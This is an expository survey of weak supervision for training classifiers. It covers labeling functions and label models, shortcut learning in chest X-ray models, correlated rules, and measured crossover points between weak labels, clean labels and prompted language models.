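Separate inputs help by making the rules' mistakes harder for the end model to learn. One of Dunnmon and colleagues' example rules marks a report as abnormal if it contains a word beginning with "pneumo". Suppose 400 of an archive's 1,000 exams are abnormal. The rule marks 240 of them, plus 60 normal exams with reports such as "no pneumothorax". If every unmarked exam counts as normal, 220 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

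An end model that takes the reports as input could learn to rely on "pneumo" and repeat all 220 mistakes, but an image model doesn't receive the text. If the mistakes have nothing to do with how the X-rays look, then 60% of abnormal X-rays of any given appearance have the label "abnormal", and so do 10% of normal ones. The image model fits these labels best by predicting a probability of 0.6 for abnormal X-rays and 0.1 for normal ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classifies every X-ray correctly. It could repeat the rule's mistakes only by memorizing individual images.

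Blum and Mitchell (1998) proved a general version of this argument in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*. They considered examples with two views, such as the words on a web page and the words in links to it. They assumed that either view is enough to determine the correct label and that the views are conditionally independent given the label, just as the simplest label models assume that votes are. Under these assumptions, the mistakes of a rule that uses the first view act as random label errors when a model is trained on the second.

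Let p be the share of positive examples, c the share that the rule marks positive, and q the rule's precision. The rule's error rates on true positives and true negatives add up to

1 − c(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

In the example, p = 0.4, c = 0.3 and q = 0.8, so the sum is 0.5, which matches the wrong labels on 40% of abnormal exams and 10% of normal exams. Any kind of classifier that can be learned from randomly corrupted labels can be learned here as long as the sum is below 1. That only requires q to be greater than p, meaning that exams the rule marks are more likely than average to be positive. A weaker rule may need a different cutoff. If it found only 160 of the 400 abnormal exams, the image model would predict 0.4 for abnormal X-rays, and a cutoff of 0.5 would miss all of them. The ranking and the AUC would still be perfect.

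Blum and Mitchell's theorem assumes that the second view is enough by itself to determine the label, so a model that learns from it could correct every labeling mistake. The assumptions of the first data programming theorem ruled out such corrections.

In co-training, each model labels examples for the other, whereas a radiology pipeline passes labels only from text to images. Blum and Mitchell used co-training to identify course home pages among 1,051 university web pages, starting with 12 labeled ones. The error rate of the two models combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. The page-text model's error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.2%, but the link-text model's fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words.

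Blum and Mitchell remarked that their theorem could be read as a reason to doubt its independence assumption, since the assumption would let a program learn a task from unlabeled examples and one slightly useful hint. The assumption probably fails in radiology. A large collapsed lung is easy to see and gets a plain description, while a faint one may get a vague sentence that no rule recognizes. The wrong labels are then concentrated among faint cases, which the image model can learn to call normal. Later bounds allow some dependence between the views.

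### When the image reveals the source of the mistake

A more serious failure can occur when something outside the patient affects both the report and the image. Suppose one hospital's report template always includes the line "Pneumothorax: none". The "pneumo" rule would then mark every patient there as abnormal. The image model can't see the template, but if it can recognize that hospital's X-rays, it can learn to label them all abnormal.

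Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to identify which of three hospital systems an X-ray came from. It was right on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai.

They also trained a network to detect pneumonia at those two hospitals, using labels that programs had extracted from the reports. By these labels, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH's showed pneumonia. The network's AUC was 93.1 on new X-rays from the two hospitals together, but 81.5 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking for pneumonia, gave an AUC of 86.1. Within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network scored 80.5 and 73.3.

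The shortcut here was the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals, not the wording of a template. Zech and colleagues confirmed this by resampling the data. When they made pneumonia about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, scores rose on new X-rays from those two hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana. When they made the rates equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it had trained on. The Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia cases, so a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. Some of the original difference in rates may also have come from the labels, because a different program read each hospital's reports.

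The X-ray machine can leave a similar trace. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) found that networks for detecting COVID-19 worked at a second institution only if its machines converted X-rays into brightness in the same way as the first's.

A test set from the same hospitals can't expose such a shortcut, particularly if its labels come from the same rules. The safest test uses clean labels from a hospital that contributed no training data. Dunnmon and colleagues took all their data from one hospital and acknowledge that their results don't address performance at others. Even within one hospital, a network can detect where an image was taken. Zech and colleagues' networks could also distinguish the emergency department's X-rays from those of the inpatient wards.

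## Shared and systematic errors that the end model reproduces

An end model can learn any labeling mistake that follows a pattern in its own input. The hospital shortcut is one example. Mistakes that follow no such pattern act as random noise and average out with enough examples.

Suppose the end model can't distinguish between the sentences in a group whose correct label is false, so it gives them all the label that most of them received in training. If each weak label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five labels is wrong 5.8% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Now suppose the sentences all contain "none of the patients", and the rules ignore the negation and mislabel 80% of them. The majority of five labels is right only 5.8% of the time, and the majority of 25 is almost never right. More unlabeled data reduces the effect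 of chance in both cases, which makes the end model more accurate in the first case but less accurate in the second, where the majority is right only by chance.

As unlabeled data grows, the predictions of a flexible end model trained on the noise-aware loss approach the average weak label for each input. The model picks the right class wherever that average is on the correct side of 0.5. It misclassifies the other inputs, and more data labeled by the same functions can't correct those errors.

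### When labeling functions share a mistake

Suppose two identical labeling functions are 60% accurate, and a third is 80% accurate and errs independently of them. Majority vote always follows the pair, so it is right 60% of the time, while the third function alone would be right 80% of the time.

A label model that assumes conditional independence makes the same choice with more confidence. The copies agree with each other on every example, and each agrees with the third function on 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. Twice each agreement rate minus 1 gives 1, 0.12 and 0.12. The triplet formula from earlier then gives

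e₁² = 1 × 0.12 / 0.12 = 1 and e₃² = 0.12 × 0.12 / 1 = 0.0144,

so the estimated accuracies are 100% for the copies and 56% for the best function. Where the third function disagrees with the pair, majority vote gives the pair's answer a probability of two thirds, while this label model gives it 100%.

Ratner and colleagues describe a more extreme case in Example 3.1 of the Snorkel paper. Five functions always vote the same way and are 50% accurate, while five others are 99% accurate and err independently. Under a model that assumes all ten functions err independently, the most likely accuracy estimates are 100% for the five identical functions and 50% for the five accurate ones.

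The reversal happens because the model has to treat one group as coin flips, and the copies' perfect agreement is slightly easier to explain than the good functions' near-perfect agreement. If the copies are always right and the others guess, each row of votes has a probability of ½ × (½)⁵, or 1 in 64. If the good functions are 99% accurate and the copies guess independently, the typical probability is about 1 in 85. This difference multiplies with every example, so after 100 examples the wrong explanation is typically more than a trillion times as likely as the other one. The resulting weak labels are no better than coin flips, yet the model gives them a probability of 100%. Majority vote would be right about 74% of the time if it broke ties at random.

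The end model can't always learn the mistakes that labeling functions share. If the errors of the identical 60% functions were unrelated to the text and equally common in both classes, an end model could still learn the task from their labels, given enough data. But functions usually share mistakes because they react to the same thing. Ratner and colleagues saw users write variations of the same text pattern, apply one rule to both words and their dictionary forms, and look up names in overlapping databases. An end model trained on the same text can often learn what triggers these mistakes.

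### Learning which functions are correlated

A label model that accounts for correlations between functions can avoid counting the same evidence twice. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find these correlations from the votes alone. For each function, the method fits a model that predicts its vote from the other functions' votes, averaging over the unknown true label. A penalty pushes the strength of each possible correlation toward zero, and the method keeps only the correlations whose strength stays above a threshold ε.

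For n functions with only pairwise correlations, they prove that the method finds the exact structure with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of unlabeled examples is at least

(64n / c²κ²) · ln(4n/δ).

Here κ is the strength of the weakest real dependency, and c measures how much a function's own vote helps to estimate its dependencies. The requirement grows only slightly faster than n, although the number of possible pairs grows as n². The proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution of votes and labels.

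Bach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks of extracting information from documents.

| Task | Functions | Correlations found | F1, independent model | F1, learned correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names | 233 | 315 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| Chemical causes disease | 33 | 21 | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Polarity of electronic parts | 12 | 32 | 88.1 | 88.7 |

The gain was largest for disease names, where many functions searched the same branches of one medical dictionary. Precision rose by 7.6 points there and recall fell by 3.5. Bach and colleagues also added copies of a random function to the chemical task. The independent model's accuracy estimate for the copies rose as their number grew. The model with learned correlations identified the copies as dependent and kept them from outvoting the real functions.

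The threshold matters because a low ε adds weak or accidental correlations. Ratner and colleagues propose lowering it until the number of correlations rises sharply. They pooled all 125 functions that participants in a user study had written for the married-couples task. At the chosen threshold, the label model reached an F1 of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best participant's own functions. Both scores are for the label model alone, and some of the difference may come from the extra functions rather than structure learning. On the chemical task, the rule improved the score by 0.7 points, and adding more correlations made the label model overfit.

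*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) later gave a method with better theoretical rates, but finding real dependencies doesn't guarantee a better end model. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) wrote 135 keyword functions for IMDb reviews and 85 for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. Many pairs were obviously related, such as "worth" and "not worth", where the second should overrule the first. They ranked the dependencies by strength using the true labels, added them to the label model strongest first, and trained a small neural network on its output.

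On IMDb, adding 5 or 15 dependencies raised the AUC by less than half a point. Compared with ignoring dependencies, adding more lowered the AUC by up to 4 points on one dataset and 8 on the other. The added dependencies still made sense to a reader, and they were chosen more carefully than a team without true labels could have managed. Dependencies found with Bach and colleagues' method also made the end model worse.

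Rühling Cachay and colleagues prove that modeling dependencies between labeling functions can change a weak label's probability by at most half the total change in the functions' accuracy weights plus a quarter of the total strength of the dependencies. If the accuracy weights stay the same, five dependencies of strength 0.2 can change the probability by at most 0.25. With 20 such dependencies the bound is 1, which is no restriction because a probability can't change by more than 1. They suspect that the functions were already nearly independent, so most of the added dependency terms only introduced error.

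The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, because Bach and colleagues' gains came from modeling simple pairwise correlations on tasks with heavily redundant functions, while the losses came from modeling more complicated relations, such as one function correcting another. A sensible approach is to remove obvious duplicates by hand, start with the independent model or majority vote, and add dependencies only if they improve results on a small clean validation set.

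### Tracing a wrong prediction to a vote

Another approach traces the end model's mistakes to the votes that caused them. *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits the noise-aware loss into one term for each combination of example, function and class. If two functions vote true and one votes false, each vote accounts for a third of the soft majority-vote label. The example's loss then has three terms, each equal to a third of the ordinary loss for the label that the function voted for.

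They then estimate how the loss on a test example would change if one vote's term had slightly more weight in the training loss. The estimate is −gᵀH⁻¹v, where g is the gradient of the test loss, v is the gradient of the vote's term, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means the vote pushes the end model toward the mistake. Adding up the values for a labeling function or a training example gives its total influence.

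In one test, the labeling functions were image classifiers trained on other styles of picture, such as paintings and clip art, and the end model mistook a photograph of a dog for a golf club. The most influential training image was the same mislabeled picture of a dog with two different label models, but the most influential labeling function was the painting classifier with one and the clip-art classifier with the other. Examining only the training examples would not have revealed this difference.

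The method can also rank votes by how likely they are to be wrong. Across 13 datasets, its average precision was 0.88 with majority-vote labels and 0.70 and 0.76 with the other two label models. Checking each vote against similar validation examples, by comparison, reached 0.64 with majority-vote labels. Removing harmful terms and retraining on the majority-vote labels cut the average test loss from 0.78 to 0.51, while removing whole training examples cut it only to 0.66.

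All of these uses require clean labels to identify which predictions are wrong, and a mistake that never occurs in the validation set can't be traced. The main experiments also used logistic regression as the end model, and influence estimates are much easier to compute for logistic regression than for a large network.

### Groups on which the rules work worse

A labeling function can be accurate on average and still fail on one group of people. *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision* (Shin, Cromp and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that uses a credit-score threshold to label loan applications. Immigrants have had less time to build a credit history, so the rule may work well for other applicants and badly for them.

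In their model, each labeling function works best at one point, where its weight is θ, and the weight falls to θ/(1 + d) at distance d. With θ = 1.1, the function is right 90% of the time at its best point, 75% at a distance of 1, and 55% at a distance of 9. They prove that as a group moves farther from that point, the function's accuracy on it approaches 50%, even if a perfectly fair classifier exists for the true labels. On Adult, a dataset of census records, one of their functions was right 90–100% of the time in one group and 60–70% in the other.

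Their remedy estimates each function's accuracy in each group from agreement rates. If a function's accuracy differs enough between groups, the remedy matches each example in the group with lower accuracy to a similar example in the other group and copies the function's vote on that example. Some versions first shift one group's data to line up with the other's. The table shows results before and after the correction for one such version, with logistic regression as the end model. The gap is the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions, in percentage points.

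| Dataset | Accuracy | F1 | Gap | Gap when trained on clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 71.7 → 72.3 | 58.7 → 59.0 | 47.5 → 42.9 | 21.6 |
| Bank Marketing | 67.4 → 84.7 | 25.8 → 51.5 | 54.3 → 12.2 | 12.8 |
| CivilComments | 85.4 → 88.2 | 22.3 → 4.7 | 56.0 → 2.8 | 8.3 |
| HateXplain | 58.4 → 61.2 | 59.0 → 68.7 | 17.0 → 7.2 | 23.8 |
| CelebA | 86.6 → 87.2 | 87.9 → 88.5 | 30.8 → 30.6 | 30.7 |
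| UTKFace | 79.1 → 80.4 | 79.1 → 79.8 | 17.2 → 13.0 | 13.3 |

Accuracy rose on all six datasets, but the CivilComments result is not a real success. Only about 10% of its comments are positive, and an F1 of 4.7 means the corrected model finds hardly any of them. It treats the groups alike because it flags almost nothing. On HateXplain, the model trained on clean labels had a larger gap between groups than either weakly supervised model, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself mean fewer labeling errors.

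Another version, which shifts the data with a linear map, lowered accuracy on Adult from 71.7% to 56.0% and widened the gap from 47.5 to 89.3 points. Shin and colleagues suspect that the dataset's categorical features distorted the distances used for matching. A team without clean labels might not have noticed the failure. The method also requires that the groups be known or guessed, and it uses agreement between labeling functions to estimate where each one does badly. If every function makes the same mistake about a group, they agree, so the method estimates that they do well on that group.

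### Which errors the end model inherits

In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) derive exactly which errors pass from the labels to the end model in a simple setting. They call the source of the labels the supervisor and the end model the student. Both predict numbers, and error is the average squared difference from the truth. The student can represent only some functions of the input, such as weighted sums of fixed features. With unlimited training data, it learns the representable function closest to the supervisor's labels, called their projection.

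The projection divides the supervisor's error into a part inside the student's space, which the student can represent and learns, and a part outside it, which the projection removes. Suppose a student predicts a review's rating from features that capture only its tone. If the supervisor overrates enthusiastic reviews, the student learns that error, but it doesn't learn an error such as overrating long reviews if length is unrelated to tone.

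Let I be the average squared error inside the space, O the same outside it, and A the error that the student would have after training on clean labels. The inside and outside parts are orthogonal, so their squares simply add up:

- Supervisor's error: I + O
- Student's error: A + I
- Gain from training the student: O − A

The student therefore beats its supervisor exactly when the error it filters out is larger than the error caused by its own limits. If it can represent the truth perfectly, A is zero and the gain is O, which then equals the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, known as the misfit. Li and Cai credit this result to Charikar and colleagues (2024). When A isn't zero, the misfit also includes parts of the truth that the student can't represent, so a large misfit no longer proves a gain.

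Li and Cai illustrate the result using a student with A = 2 and two supervisors with errors of 8 and 2 (an average of 5). The table gives the student's error after training on each supervisor separately.

| Where the errors lie | Trained on the supervisor with error 8 | Trained on the supervisor with error 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 8 outside the student's space, the 2 inside | 2 | 4 | 3 |
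| The 8 inside, the 2 outside | 10 | 2 | 6 |

The supervisors are equally accurate in both rows, but the student's average error is 3 in one row and 6 in the other. In the top row, the less accurate supervisor produces the more accurate student, because the student filters out all of that supervisor's error.

Choosing weights to make the combined labels as accurate as possible can therefore make the student less accurate. In the top row, the most accurate combination gives the supervisors weights of 20% and 80% and has an error of 1.6. A student trained on it has an error of 2 + 0.8² × 2 = 3.28, while one trained on the worse supervisor alone has an error of 2. Label models are designed to produce accurate labels, so this may be one reason a better label model doesn't always produce a better end model.

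The exact result holds for squared error and a linear student whose settings don't depend on the labels. It doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network, and Li and Cai tested it only on synthetic data.

### Why disagreement can't reveal an error that all functions share

To use these formulas, a team would have to know the supervisors' errors, but comparing the supervisors' ratings shows only how those errors differ. If three supervisors rate a film 7, 8 and 9, the true rating may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and 1, or it may be 5, with errors of 2, 3 and 4. Comparing the ratings can't distinguish these cases, because subtracting one rating from another cancels any error they share. Rating more films doesn't help, since the supervisors could share the same error on every film.

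Li and Cai show that the missing information can change what a team should do. In their example, the input has three independent features u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1, and the student can use only u and z. One supervisor predicts 2u + z + v and the other predicts −2u + z − v. The truth is either ½u + v or its negative, and the unlabeled data looks the same in both cases. Training the student on the first supervisor raises the error by 1 in the first case and lowers it by 3 in the second. The best weights on the two supervisors also change, from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8. Without clean labels, any method for deciding whether training helps is wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

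Label models avoid this ambiguity by assuming that errors are unrelated, which unlabeled data can't confirm. Li and Cai find that, with at least three supervisors, a suitable version of this assumption leaves only one unknown number for choosing the weights but doesn't determine whether the student outperforms its supervisors.

Clean labels supply what is missing, and sometimes very few are enough. The gain for a projecting student equals

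average of d² − 2 × average of (truth × d),

where d is the supervisor's prediction minus the student's. Only the last average requires clean labels, and a team can estimate it by multiplying each clean label by d and averaging. In the example above, d is simply v for the first supervisor. The truth has the same sign as v in one case and the opposite sign in the other, so a single noise-free label would settle the question.

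Choosing weights for m supervisors requires at most m − 1 such averages, however many features the student has. If labels are coded as 1 and −1 and the supervisors' and student's predictions are known exactly, estimating these averages from n clean labels adds at most (m − 1)/n to the expected error. With five supervisors and 100 clean labels, this bound is 0.04, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

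These guarantees are averages over all inputs, and a random sample can miss a rare group. If the functions share a mistake on 1% of examples, a random set of 100 clean labels has a 37% chance of including none of those examples. A team that suspects a particular mistake, such as ignoring negation, should deliberately label some examples where it could occur.

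## Comparing weak supervision with training on a few clean labels

Most teams whose end models outperformed their labeling functions also had clean labels, which they used to tune the model and decide when to stop training. They could have trained on those labels directly. If that had produced a better model, there would have been little point in writing the labeling functions, even if the end model clearly outperformed them.

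### Snorkel's user study

In 2017, Ratner and colleagues tested whether writing labeling functions is a better use of a day than labeling examples by hand. They invited 15 researchers with little or no experience with Snorkel to a workshop. The first day lasted seven hours, including 2.5 hours for writing labeling functions for the married-couples task. For comparison, the team trained models on sets of about 2,500 hand labels, the number one crowd worker could produce in seven hours at 10 seconds per label.

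One participant wrote no functions. The other 14 participants' models had an average F1 of 30.4, compared with 20.9 for the models trained on hand-labeled sets, and eight of the 14 matched or beat the models trained on hand labels. The best participant's model scored 48.7, which was 19.2 points above the best model trained on hand labels. The worst scored 12.0, about the same as the worst model trained on hand labels.

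This is a good result for beginners, but the participants also had a labeled development set to check their functions against. The paper describes this set only as small, but the development set in its main experiment on the same task had 2,796 pairs, more than the hand-labeled models trained on. Only about 8% of the pairs are true, so 2,500 labels would have included roughly 200 positive examples. The paper's text models were LSTMs, which usually need far more labels than the pretrained language models that replaced them.

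### Training on the validation labels

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on only the clean validation labels in WRENCH, using the same settings for every dataset. Earlier papers had used these labels for tuning. The validation sets for the eight datasets in the study contain between about 200 and 12,000 clean labels. The fine-tuned model outperformed six weak supervision methods in all but one case.

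The researchers then reduced the number of clean labels. End models tuned only on weak labels had barely outperformed those labels, but tuning on a few clean labels was usually enough for a clear gain. In most cases, the benefit leveled off at about 30 clean labels per class, or 200 sentences for named-entity tasks.

The same few labels were often more useful for training than for tuning. Zhu and colleagues compared COSINE, the self-training method, which used the labels for tuning, with models trained directly on them. COSINE did better with fewer than five clean examples per class. With 10 per class, LoRA, a technique that updates only a small part of the network, did better on three of the four text classification tasks. The exception was AGNews, where COSINE still led LoRA by about a point at 20 per class but did worse than a similar technique. On relation classification tasks, direct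 training needed 10 to 20 examples per class to beat COSINE.

Named-entity tasks needed 50 labeled sentences on CoNLL-03 and 400 on OntoNotes. These sentences take longer to label because each can contain several names, but 400 is only 0.3% of the number that COSINE trained on.

For a task with two classes, such as classifying movie reviews as positive or negative, 10 examples per class means 20 labels. Few teams would write labeling functions to avoid labeling 20 reviews. Zhu and colleagues also point out that writing the functions takes someone who knows the subject and can program, so the functions may cost more than the labels they replace.

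### Continuous fine-tuning

A team that has both kinds of labels can use continuous fine-tuning, which trains the end model on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones. The order matters because 50 clean labels mixed into 20,000 weak ones would account for only 0.25% of the training loss. Zhu and colleagues tried such a mixture and a version in which half of every training batch was clean. Both usually did worse than continuous fine-tuning.

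*Stronger Than You Think*, the 2025 benchmark paper, repeats these experiments. The table shows its results in percent accuracy. "Weak" means training on weak labels and using the clean ones only to decide when to stop, and "both" means continuous fine-tuning. The majority-vote column comes from Zhu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Majority vote | Clean, 5 per class | Weak | Both | Clean, 50 per class | Weak | Both |
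|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 81.2 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 85.9 | 87.1 |
| IMDb | 73.9 | 63.0 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| Yelp | 73.3 | 76.7 | 84.3 | 91.5 | 94.7 | 86.8 | 94.3 |
| TREC | 62.6 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 81.5 | 91.1 | 67.8 | 91.0 |
| ChemProt | 55.1 | 42.0 | 51.8 | 57.3 | 70.7 | 58.3 | 73.7 |
| SemEval | 77.3 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 86.8 | 85.5 | 83.7 | 91.6 |

SemEval doesn't have 50 clean labels for every class, so its last three figures must use fewer. The majority-vote figures seem to count only covered examples, which makes majority vote look more accurate. On ChemProt, majority vote is right on 55.1% of the covered examples, but on only 49.0% of all examples if it guesses on the uncovered ones.

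An end model can outperform its labeling functions and still be a worse choice than a model trained on a few clean labels. With 50 clean examples per class available, the end model trained on weak labels beat majority vote on all six datasets, but a model trained on the clean labels alone beat it on every one, by 23 points on TREC.

Continuous fine-tuning made the weak labels more useful. With five clean examples per class, it was 14 points more accurate on average than training on the clean examples alone. With 50 per class, the advantage shrank to 1.7 points. At five per class, however, it did worse on AGNews and IMDb than the weak labels alone.

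Continuous fine-tuning also removed most of the difference between simple and elaborate methods. Zhu and colleagues found that after this step, a model first trained in the ordinary way on weak labels did about as well as one trained with COSINE, or better.

They also varied the share of clean examples whose weak labels were already correct, while keeping the number of examples fixed. Results were best when this share was around 50% and fell substantially when it exceeded 70%. A clean example that agrees with its weak label may only reinforce the rule. For example, if a rule labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive, a positive review with that word fits both the rule and the true sentiment, while a negative review with that word shows the model where the rule fails.

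This creates a practical problem when the weak labels are fairly accurate. If 80% of them are correct, about 80% of a random clean sample will agree with them. To build a set of 50 in which only half agree, a team would have to label about 125 examples and set aside 75. The experiment compared sets of equal size, so it doesn't show whether using the selected 50 is better than using all 125.

### Crossover points on harder tasks

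*Stronger Than You Think* argues that weak supervision looked unhelpful because the older benchmark tasks were too easy. Most of those tasks have a small number of similarly sized classes and need little expert knowledge. The paper's new benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has tasks with more classes, rarer classes or specialized text.

The team measured usefulness by the crossover point, the number of clean labels at which training on them alone catches up with the better of weak supervision and continuous fine-tuning. The crossover point was below 200 on four of six older datasets. It was above 1,000 on Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, and on Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories. Claude9, which identifies eight kinds of unfair clauses in terms of service, had no crossover within the 200 clean labels available.

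The size of the gap between weak supervision and training on a few clean labels matters as much as the point where it closes. The table gives accuracy for the first two tasks and macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) for Claude9.

| Task | Clean labels | Clean labels alone | Continuous fine-tuning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 62 | 23.6 | 56.5 | +32.9 |
| Banking77 | 250 | 57.1 | 75.2 | +18.1 |
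| Banking77 | 500 | 75.2 | 82.2 | +7.0 |
| Banking77 | 1,000 | 84.9 | 86.5 | +1.6 |
| Amazon31 | 363 | 66.0 | 68.5 | +2.5 |
| Amazon31 | 5,805 | 79.0 | 79.2 | +0.2 |
| Claude9 | 50 | 16.5 | 34.5 | +18.0 |
| Claude9 | 200 | 34.7 | 58.2 | +23.5 |

On Amazon31, the two curves are so close together that the high crossover point means little. It is also hard to check, because the underlying reviews are no longer publicly available and the released benchmark does not include the dataset.

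Claude9 is a stronger case. More than 90% of its sentences contain no unfair clause, so a random sample of 200 includes fewer than 20 examples across all eight kinds. The labeling functions, which a law student wrote, can be run on the whole training set to find them. The paper's text gives the remaining gap as 5%, but its table shows 23.5 points of macro F1. The models have almost the same accuracy because both classify the common sentences correctly. A team labeling by hand could also search for likely examples of the rare clauses, which would probably narrow the difference.

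On Banking77, the weak labels saved fewer clean labels than the crossover point suggests. Continuous fine-tuning with 250 clean labels reached 75.2%, the same as training on 500 clean labels alone, so it saved 250 labels. But writing the labeling functions also used 250 labeled development examples, which the crossover curves leave out. Including them would remove most of the advantage. A team could recover this advantage by also using the development examples for continuous fine-tuning, since they are already labeled.

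All the weakly supervised models in the study also used clean labels for early stopping. The results therefore support combining weak labels with clean ones, but they don't show that weak supervision works without clean labels.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, and mainly about which tasks are typical. On Banking77, 1,000 labels are only 13 per class, close to the 10 to 20 per class at which Zhu and colleagues saw direct training overtake COSINE on most classification tasks. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because BoxWRENCH counts a crossover only when direct training also beats continuous fine-tuning. Both studies found that the advantage of weak labels shrinks with more clean labels, and neither found that COSINE consistently beat simpler training once clean labels were used well.

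### Better rules and new languages

Better labeling functions can raise the crossover point. The BoxWRENCH team revised the functions for ChemProt, a task of classifying relations between chemicals and proteins, with advice from a neuroscience student. Some of the old functions matched parts of words, so a search for "not" also found "notable". The team fixed these, removed inaccurate functions such as a search for "induce", and made seven functions account for where the chemical and the protein appear in the text. Coverage fell from 86% to 81%, but accuracy on covered examples rose from 55% to 63%.

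The crossover point measured by F1 rose from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600, the entire validation set. The gain in accuracy was smaller. The exact crossover is uncertain because two tables in the paper give very different accuracies, 81.6% and 61.3%, for training on all the clean labels alone.

The revision used 250 labeled examples, so repairing rules is another use for clean labels. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) automates the repair by representing each function as a tree of rules and changing the tree to correct errors on a small labeled set.

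Labeling functions can also be reused when a task changes. The MASSIVE dataset contains the same voice assistant requests in 52 languages, and the BoxWRENCH team had English functions that sort them into 18 types. To train a Chinese model, they translated the unlabeled Chinese requests into English, labeled the translations with the English functions, and trained on the original Chinese text with those labels. The crossover points for Chinese and Japanese were above 1,000 clean labels. For Norwegian, the team assumed that only a fifth of the requests were available and replaced the rest with translations of weakly labeled English requests, and the crossover point was above 1,500 clean labels.

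These savings required no new rules, but MASSIVE has the same requests in every language, and real users in different countries may ask for different things. Clean labels can also be reused across languages. The team tested an English model on translated requests, and it did worse than models trained in each language. They didn't try translating clean English training examples into the new language, which would be the closest equivalent to reusing the labeling functions.

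### Prompted language models

A team can now also prompt a language model for the label directly. *Stronger Than You Think* tested GPT-4o this way on 250 examples per task. GPT-4o did poorly on Claude9 and ChemProt, which need specialized knowledge, and well on Amazon31, possibly because its training data included the reviews.

For ordinary text tasks, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured how many clean labels a small fine-tuned model needs to outperform prompted general models such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the number of labels at which BERT or RoBERTa performed better on average. The number in parentheses is a stricter threshold that allows for variation between training runs.

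| Task | To beat prompting without examples | To beat prompting with examples |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews topics | 40 (60) | 300 (800) |
| TREC question types | 30 (50) | 250 (600) |
| SST2 movie sentiment | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) |
| BoolQ yes-or-no questions | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) |

The study used no labeling functions, so it can't show whether weak supervision beats prompting. It does show that prompted models are much more competitive on some tasks than on others. The models it tested are now several generations old, and current ones would probably raise these thresholds.

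Prompting was less useful on tabular data. In *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026), the best prompted model had an average AUC of 71.4 across 32 datasets with no examples, while a model designed for tables reached 75.3 with only 16 labeled examples. Clean labels can also improve the language model itself. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a GPT model to classify German survey answers raised macro F1 to 87, which was 16 points higher than prompting it with examples.

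A prompted model can also supply weak labels. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) used BiomedCLIP, which matches medical images to text, to label training images for smaller networks. On images of lymph-node tissue, adding 50,000 of these labels to 10 clean ones raised AUC from 57.9 to 84.6, but adding them to 5,000 clean ones lowered it from 97.0 to 87.4.

The weak labels did so much harm partly because the team mixed them with the clean ones and weighted every example equally, so the 5,000 clean examples carried only 9% of the total weight. The networks also gained little over the model that labeled their data. That model had an AUC of 84, while six networks of very different sizes had best scores between 84.1 and 86.5 with at most 50 clean labels.

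The crossover point was about 100 clean labels for lymph nodes, 20 to 50 for skin images and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. Among the chest X-ray classes, it ranged from 50 labels for "no finding" to more than 5,000 for pneumonia, so an average can hide classes for which weak labels do harm from the start. The skin result is less certain because, with 100 clean labels, adding weak labels lowered the score by 5.1 points in the main experiment but raised it by 5.3 in a later test in the same paper.

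### How to draw a crossover curve

Crossover points vary so much between tasks that a team should measure its own. The following procedure combines the safeguards from these studies:

1. Label a random test set and use it only for the final comparison. With 400 examples and an accuracy near 80%, each score has a standard error of 2 points, so a gap of a point or two could easily be chance.
2. Record the full cost of the weak labels, including the hours spent writing functions and every clean label used to check them. At 10 seconds per label, eight hours would buy about 2,900 hand labels. At two minutes per label, they would buy 240.
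3. Draw clean training sets of increasing size, such as 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples. Repeat this with several random draws.
4. At each size, train the same pretrained model on the clean labels alone, on the weak labels alone, and with continuous fine-tuning. No method should use clean labels outside that set for tuning or early stopping.
5. Score at least one prompted language model on the same test set, and don't assume that the newest is best. In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification* (2026), GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.1.
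6. Plot the average score and the spread for each method, with separate curves for important classes. The first crossover is where clean labels alone have the best average. Pecher and colleagues also mark a stricter one, where the average minus one standard deviation exceeds the other method's average plus one standard deviation.

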